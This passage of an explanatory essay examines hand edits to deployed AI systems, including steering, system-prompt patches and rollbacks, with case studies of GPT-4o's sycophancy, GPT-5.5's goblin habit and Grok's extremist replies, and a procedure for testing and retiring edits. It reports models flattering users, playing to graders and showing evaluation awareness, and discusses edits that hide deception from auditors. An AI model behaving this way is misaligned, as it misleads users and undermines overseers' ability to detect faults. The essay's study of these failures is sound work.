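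In a second experiment, on a different version of the model, the auditors steered against signs that it was anticipating how a grader would score its code. The model then made fewer statements about its own good conduct and flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls. Its training reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests it had learned these habits partly because graders rewarded them. The auditors saw little change in the solutions, though they didn't measure this.

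Later system cards have relied more on reading activations than on changing them. The white-box section of the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which examined the model's internal states, used a tool that translates activations into text and reported no steering test. In the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Steering is one of the few ways to find out, provided that the comparison includes enough meaningless vectors.

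Anthropic also planned to steer a model in public use. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the original June card for Fable 5, in which the company said it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Users would not have known that their answers were worse. Forethought argues that this plausibly conflicted with Claude's published constitution, which tells the model to be open about any way it fails to help. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an older model. In Anthropic's own apps, users now see which model answered.

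## Prompt patches and rollbacks in deployed chatbots

The quickest way to correct a deployed chatbot is to change its system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before every conversation. The model reads them together with the user's message, so a new sentence can affect every conversation that starts afterwards. Like steering, a prompt edit works at run time without changing the weights, but it needs no access to the model's activations.

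System prompt edits are routine. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list one from May 2025 that was meant to make GPT-4o call its image generator when users wanted a picture, and one from January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But a model may not follow its prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does.

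### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

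| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The first account appears |
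| Friday 2 May | The second account appears |

Complaints had started almost at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April chief executive Sam Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix.

OpenAI didn't publish the old and new prompts, but a user got the model to reveal them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe"; in the new one, it told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the cause of the problem, though an employee had at first blamed the old system message.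 It also confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. OpenAI published no measurement of how much the new prompt helped.

### The training signals and the missed warnings

The sycophancy came from changes in training. OpenAI updates its chat models by fine-tuning them on good answers and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

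An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
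| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each move 0.2 of the weight to user ratings would both pass if tested separately, because honest answers would still score higher than flattering ones. Combining the changes would reverse that order. OpenAI tested many adjustments separately before combining them. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery.

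OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, since user approval had helped push the model towards flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

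The company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively, so it said it would explain even small updates and their known limitations.

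For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI trained directly against sycophancy by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast main model. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test score, that drop may be partly an artefact. But early measurements on real traffic also showed that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures compare two different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the new reward.

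### What a rollback removes

OpenAI also meant the April update to improve GPT-4o's timing in saving memories and its problem-solving in science and mathematics, according to the company's release notes. The rollback removed those changes along with the flattery, because training had blended all the adjustments into one set of weights and OpenAI had to replace the whole set. A doctor using GAM Changer can undo the edit to one curve and keep the rest, but OpenAI would have had to train another version to keep the improvements without the flattery.

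OpenAI made the same trade-off again in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

A rollback also restores whatever was wrong with the old version. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. Still, a rollback has the large advantage over a new prompt that the company already knows how the old model behaves with real users.

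### Goblins in GPT-5.5

Rolling back a model doesn't help when the previous version has the same fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

Staff traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language but didn't mention goblins. The reward used to train the personality was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

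Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI suggests that the habit then reinforced itself because developers reused some of the model's own answers as fine-tuning data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data.

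These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI therefore added a prompt instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (quoted in Willison, 2026).

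The instruction was a reasonable stopgap for a mostly harmless habit, and far cheaper than retraining GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't report how often the habit appeared with and without the instruction, so it is unclear how well it worked. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could compare the two themselves. The April account has no figures for later models either, so it doesn't show whether the changes to training ended the habit.

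The episode also shows that behaviour produced under one prompt can end up in the weights and appear under other prompts. An editor could use this. If a company trained its next model on answers that GPT-5.5 wrote under the anti-goblin instruction, the new model would probably learn to avoid goblins without the instruction, much as student models trained on a steered model's output pick up the steering.

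### Prompt edits that caused the harm

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began to post extremist replies, an episode known as "MechaHitler". In an explanation reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model, which itself had not changed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update accidentally added old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI switched the bot off on X about 16 hours later, at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

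To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three instructions. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, the last two led Grok to continue it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk as saying that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts".

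Most of the added lines look harmless. One was an instruction to reply in the language of the post, and another was to make clear when Grok was guessing. Even the instruction about tone resembles the line about vibes in ChatGPT's old prompt, which OpenAI found had not caused the flattery. An editor therefore can't judge a line by reading it in isolation, just as an XCON maintainer couldn't judge a rule without knowing which others would match. xAI published no results from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the three lines did harm only in combination.

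xAI normally tested Grok's prompt against a range of simulated users before a release, but the old instructions reached the public bot anyway. Afterwards the company deleted them, reran the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. An incident two months earlier had already exposed weak control over changes to Grok. When the bot began to make false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, xAI explained that an employee had bypassed code review to modify it, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports.

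A well-tested edit can do damage too, though usually of a milder kind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so in April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Users were already complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two unrelated changes made in March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how staff investigated by removing lines from the prompt one by one and running a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop caused by the length limit, and Anthropic withdrew the line after four days.

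It was easy to remove because it was a single sentence and nothing else had to go with it. It was harder to find because the three changes had affected different users at different times, and their combined effects looked like a general decline. Anthropic now promises to test every change to this prompt on each model separately, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's ability.

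### The same words in a new model

A prompt copied word for word into a new model may work differently, because its effect also depends on the model's weights. Even if an instruction always lowered the log-odds of a bad habit by 2, how much less often the habit appeared would depend on how common it was without the instruction.

| Habit without the instruction | Habit with it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
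| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 55% |

A prompt patch that nearly eliminates a fault in one model could leave it in more than half of another model's answers. The same instruction may also have a stronger or weaker effect, since training changes how closely a model follows its prompt. OpenAI tests whether its models obey the system message when a user's message conflicts with it, for example when the user tries to extract a secret. It reported that GPT-5's main model had got worse on these tests and that it would follow up with a fix. System prompts carried over unchanged from GPT-4o may therefore have become easier for users to override.

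An instruction can also become too strong when the model changes. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 tells developers to revisit lines such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already tends to write more briefly. If that line cut an old model's answers from 400 words to 240, the same proportional cut would shorten a new model's 240-word answers to 144. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every old instruction, because the detailed directions that earlier models needed to stay on track can add noise or make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. Neither guide publishes measurements to support its advice.

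Anthropic measured the effect of the length limit across model versions, though only on one evaluation and one pair of models. It had added the limit to address the wordiness of Opus 4.7, but both that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply such instructions only to the model they were written for.

Old patches can also do harm as they accumulate. According to Willison's notes from Anthropic staff in 2026, the company had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, and long lists of things not to do can make the latest models' results worse. OpenAI's instruction about goblins, gremlins and pigeons is such a list. Once a model no longer has the habit, the instruction can only take up space or suppress legitimate mentions of these creatures. Developers can check whether the habit is gone by running the new model without the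 instruction.

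## Proposing, testing, recording and retiring an edit

An instruction like OpenAI's about goblins stays in a system prompt until somebody deletes it, and that person needs to know why it is there and how to check whether it is still necessary. There seems to be no published standard for managing hand edits to AI systems, but the experience of earlier editors and regulators' rules for banks' models and medical devices suggest a ten-step procedure.

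| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the fault | A fault that comes and goes can seem fixed by chance | Evidence |
| 2. Find the cause | Wrong data or a wrong reward can bring the fault back | Evidence, mostly from small systems |
| 3. Choose where to edit | Places differ in side effects and in how training reaches them | Evidence for the differences, judgement for the choice |
| 4. State the intended scope | Testers need to know which changes are side effects | Judgement |
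| 5. Test | Edits that pass a direct test often fail elsewhere | Strong evidence |
| 6. Approve | Editors make mistakes and disagree | Judgement, with support from regulators |
| 7. Release gradually | Real use reveals faults that tests miss | Evidence from incidents |
| 8. Monitor | Users and surrounding software change | Evidence from incidents |
| 9. Test again after every training run | Training can remove an edit or change its effects | Strong evidence |
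| 10. Replace or retire | Old edits can harm newer models | Some evidence, but the timing is judgement |

The evidence concerns the ways in which edits fail. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that follow such a procedure with organisations that don't.

### From a complaint to a proposed edit

Suppose a travel company's chatbot sometimes promises refunds on non-refundable tickets, and staff want to add a line to its system prompt forbidding this. They should first collect conversations in which it happened and run each one many times without the edit. If the chatbot makes the mistake in 20% of tries, a useless edit has an 80% chance of passing a single try, but only about a 4% chance of passing 14 in a row. Staff should also set some of the conversations aside for the final test, since an edit written around particular examples may fix only those.

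The next step is to look for the cause. A recent change to the prompt or surrounding software is the easiest cause to check. xAI did this by removing parts of Grok's prompt. Otherwise the fault may come from the training data, the reward or the representation, which here means the information the system has about its situation.

| Cause | How to check | Earlier example | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
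| Data | Look for the same pattern in the training records | Asthma patients who survived because of intensive care | Correct the records or constrain the fit |
| Reward | Score good and bad answers with the reward | Higher scores for answers that mention goblins | Change the reward |
| Representation | Check whether the inputs distinguish cases that need different treatment | An earthquake model without soil type | Supply the missing information |

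The travel chatbot may have learned from conversations in which staff offered refunds generously, or from a reward that favoured pleasing answers. It may also never receive the ticket type, in which case a line about non-refundable tickets can't work reliably.

Staff should prefer to make an edit where they can later remove it without undoing other changes. They can delete a line from the prompt, but after further training they may not be able to separate a change to the weights from the other changes. If the reward caused the fault, the company needs both a temporary edit for the model in use and a corrected reward for the next training run.

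Staff should then write down the scope. The edit should change answers about refunds on non-refundable tickets, but not answers about refundable tickets, flights the airline has cancelled, baggage or seats. It is best to write this before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to call any change intended.

### How many cases a side-effect test needs

Suppose an edit breaks a share p of the cases outside its scope. The chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

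(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 300 cases and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, only about one such test in 20 would show no failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases with no failures.

| Cases | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
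|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

These limits can still allow a lot of harm. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could pass 3,000 cases without a failure and still go wrong in up to 1,000 of those conversations.

The calculation requires independent cases that resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than the ten questions alone. A case should count as a failure only if the old version got it right and the edited version gets it wrong. Otherwise the test will count faults that the edit didn't cause.

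Cases close to the edit need their own sample because they are rare in ordinary use and the most likely to break. Suppose 1% of the travel chatbot's conversations concern refunds that customers are entitled to, and the new line makes the chatbot wrongly refuse 10% of these. The edit would break 0.1% of all conversations. If staff checked 300 random conversations, about three would concern entitled refunds, and staff would miss the fault 74% of the time. They would need about 3,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only 29 if they sampled entitled refunds directly. To show that the chatbot fails on less than about 1% of entitled refunds, they would need to check 300 of them and find no failures.

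Even if each edit has been tested separately, the final test should use the complete system with every edit in place, because small failures can add up. Twenty edits that each break a different 1% of cases would break 20% together.

### Approval and records in banking and medicine

Banks have long adjusted their models' results by hand, for instance when a model doesn't reflect a new risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls these changes post-model adjustments. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out its expectations, which took effect in May 2024 and apply to UK banks and similar firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. An April 2026 amendment, described in the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), only clarified when firms have to comply and left the text on adjustments unchanged.

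The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for each change it covers. The December 2024 version states that its recommendations aren't binding. The table compares this regime with model risk management in banks, as set out in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*.

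| | PRA: post-model adjustments | FDA: change control plans |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Why the adjustment is needed, how to calculate it, and when to reduce or remove it | Each planned change, the methods for developing, validating and releasing it, and its benefits and risks |
| Review | Independent review, more intensive for larger adjustments; approval at a suitable level for important models | The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device |
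| Expiry | No fixed date, but criteria for removal, and triggers for validation and repair if the adjustment stays in use too long | No expiry date among the plan's main components, but a section on maintenance and version control |

The PRA's approach is closer to what a hand edit needs. The independent reviewer must check whether the adjustment is still relevant and what limitation in the model made it necessary. Firms should show decision-makers the model's results with and without the adjustment. If one model feeds into another, the firm should assess the effect on both and tell the second model's owners and users.

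A change control plan can't include a correction for a fault that nobody has foreseen. Law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's 2024 draft for devices in general called for plans to contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. But a plan could suit an edit that must be repeated after every refit. The maker of a pneumonia model could describe the asthma correction in advance, and the test that each new version must pass. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) says that the same draft recommends a table linking each change to the relevant parts of the test protocol. Such a table would also help a chatbot company with dozens of prompt lines.

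Neither regime provides evidence that its requirements prevent harm. There is little experience with the FDA's plans yet because most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use them, according to a research letter covered in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The case for written approval therefore rests mainly on the common-sense view that the person who wrote an edit is badly placed to notice its faults.

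An edit's record should combine the PRA's items with the kind of history that GAM Changer keeps. It should name the fault, the suspected cause, the exact change, the intended scope, the editor and the approver. It should also include the model version on which staff tested the edit, the test results, removal instructions and a condition for retirement. A review date is useful, but it should prompt a new test rather than automatically switch off the edit, because the fault might still be there.

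### Release and monitoring

Once the edit is approved, the company should release it to a small share of users and decide beforehand what result would make it halt the release. For the travel chatbot, this could be a rise in complaints about refused refunds. If 1% of a million daily conversations use the new prompt, a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will occur about ten times a day instead of 1,000. A gradual release limits the damage only if someone can recognise those ten conversations, so staff should read a sample from within the edit's scope as well as a random one.

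Monitoring has to continue after the full release, because the model behind an application can change even if the people who edited it do nothing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it and keeping a few "canary" cases, whose answers show when the model's characteristic behaviour has changed. Fixing the version only postpones the problem, since providers eventually withdraw old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding. By then, developers could no longer compare the old and new models on their edits.

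### Testing again after every training run

A new model can score higher on average and still fail questions the old one answered correctly, which researchers call negative flips. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how common these were in three OpenAI models from 2026. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as clearly better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

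| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (percentage points) | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

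When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the answers between models, their method almost never found a clear change, so chance can't explain these results. But they chose tests of moderate difficulty for the models, so an ordinary workload may show fewer changes.

Asking each question once would have missed many regressions and flagged many changes that were not clear regressions. Xu and Wu's comparisons, including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, contained 202 clear regressions. In one randomly chosen try per model, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were clear regressions. A company that tests an edit after an upgrade should therefore repeat each important case, especially if the old answer was right only most of the time.

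The result also depends on what the test counts as correct. When Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format, the latest model's decline in following instructions shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A human reader might not notice such differences, but they could stop another program from reading the answer. The test should therefore apply the same standard as the person or program that uses the output.

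Smaller studies have found similar problems with prompts and formats. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept prompts for judging search results unchanged while replacing the model. One prompt led to many more regressions than another in nearly all the model families. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some newer Claude models failed structured-data tasks, while their code for database queries and logins stayed stable. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The cause may have been an unannounced change to the service, as the paper suggests, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

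Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which requests an update would break, so that only those would go to the old model. Using open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best signal depended on the task and the update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one trial had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. The old model corrected some errors but also got some requests wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose beforehand might do worse.

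Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises methods including distillation, combining several models, and limiting the share of flips. Distillation might carry over the old system's hand edits, as it did with steering, but it may also copy undiscovered faults.

### Correction cascades and retirement

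An edit can get in the way of a better fix. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), when most deployed models were much simpler than today's. In what they called a correction cascade, a team has a model for one problem but needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to take the first one's output and learn a small correction. Another team then corrects the corrected output, and so on.

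Suppose a model predicts that parcels to rural addresses will take three days when they actually take five, and a team adds two days to its predictions. A second team finds that the corrected predictions are a day too long for one warehouse and subtracts a day there. The model's developers then fix it to predict five days for most rural addresses and four for that warehouse. These predictions are correct, but both corrections are still in place, so the system now predicts seven days and five, even though it predicted the right times before the fix.

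If the developers judge the new model only by the whole system's accuracy, they will reject it. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They suggest either teaching the original model to make the correction by giving it inputs that distinguish the cases, or accepting the burden of a separate model. They don't report how often such cascades occur, and their corrections were trained models. But the example shows that a correction written by hand creates the same dependence.

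To avoid such a deadlock, staff should test every new model both with and without each edit.

| Without the edit | With the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | Fault absent, no new side effects | Keep the edit and update its record |
| Fault present | Fault absent, new side effects | Narrow or replace the edit |
| Fault present | Fault present | Replace the edit |
| Fault absent | Either result | Retire the edit |

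Testing every combination of many edits is impractical because 20 edits have more than a million combinations. A compromise is to test the system with all the edits, with none, and with each one removed in turn, which takes 22 versions for 20 edits. This can miss a fault that appears only when two particular edits are absent together.

A finding of "fault absent" requires as much evidence as any other clean test. A test of 300 conversations could easily miss a fault that used to occur in one in 1,000. After retiring an edit, staff should delete it but keep its test cases, because a later model may develop the same fault. Leaving unused edits in the system is also risky. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

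### When to retrain, roll back or withdraw

A rollback makes sense when the fault appeared with a recent update and the earlier version was acceptable, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. It is usually faster than diagnosing the new model, but it can have side effects. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that reversing a successful upgrade could break many more cases than the upgrade had. The company should therefore run its regression tests on the old version too, including cases that have only worked since the update.

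Retraining is the better choice when the data or reward caused the fault, provided the company corrects the cause first. It also makes sense when staff keep writing edits for the same weakness. The PRA expects banks to consider whether repeated or large adjustments indicate a flawed model that they should recalibrate or rebuild. Deciding how many edits are too many takes judgement, but one practical sign is that staff spend more time checking edits against each other than they would need to prepare better training data.

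Sometimes the only safe option is to withdraw the system or at least stop using it for the affected task. The PRA's principles allow for both strict controls and a ban on particular uses when a model has serious deficiencies. If the company can tolerate a harmful failure in no more than one case in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 independent cases without a failure, according to the sample-size formula. A company that can't run that many has no statistical basis for keeping the system in use after an edit, unless the structure of the system guarantees the limit, as it does for patients outside an edited bin in an additive model. For the travel chatbot, withdrawal could mean passing all refund questions to staff until the fix is ready.

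### Hidden faults and lost warning signs

Critics can fairly object that patching removes the complaints that would have led someone to fix the cause. Suppose a fault affects 2% of requests and an edit catches 95% of those, so users see it in 0.1% of requests. If the underlying fault then triples to 6%, users see it in 0.3%, which still looks like a large improvement on the original 2%.

Testing without the edit would reveal the increase. Staff can do this away from users, on saved requests, and plot both rates over time. They should also keep the original fault report open until they have removed the cause, even after the edit goes live. The PRA's triggers for prolonged use have a similar purpose, since they oblige a bank to start repairs if an adjustment lasts too long.

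This answer is weaker when the edit acts on the same signal that overseers use to find the fault. Suppose auditors detect deception by reading one direction in a model's activations, and somebody suppresses that direction to make the model more honest. The auditors' readings will fall whether or not the model has stopped deceiving people. This worry is realistic because, in the earlier experiments, small language models rebuilt a removed concept in other neurons, and larger ones went back to refusing requests while the edit in their weights stayed almost intact. Overseers should therefore keep at least one independent behavioural test that nobody uses for editing or training. No study has shown how well this would work against a model that hides a fault, so the objection remains strong in this case.

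### Wrong edits

People also make bad edits, even when they know the subject. The engineers who edited the earthquake model spoiled more of its predictions than they fixed. Another common mistake, described in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, is to assume that a prompt change that sounds like good practice will help every application.

People also choose the data, the reward and which trained model to release, so avoiding hand edits would not remove human error. A hand edit at least gives a reviewer one specific change to examine. The review needs to be independent, and the release system should enforce it. An xAI employee bypassed code review and changed Grok, so a written rule was evidently not enough.

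A reviewer can catch some mistakes by asking the editor to predict the result before the test, such as "refund promises on non-refundable tickets will fall below 1%, and refusals of valid refunds will not rise". If the result contradicts the prediction, the editor has probably misunderstood the cause. In medicine, the relevant outcome may take months to observe, and existing records may not include it. The editor should then go no further than the evidence supports, as the doctors did when they set the asthma score to zero. A later editor can change the score once someone has measured the effect.
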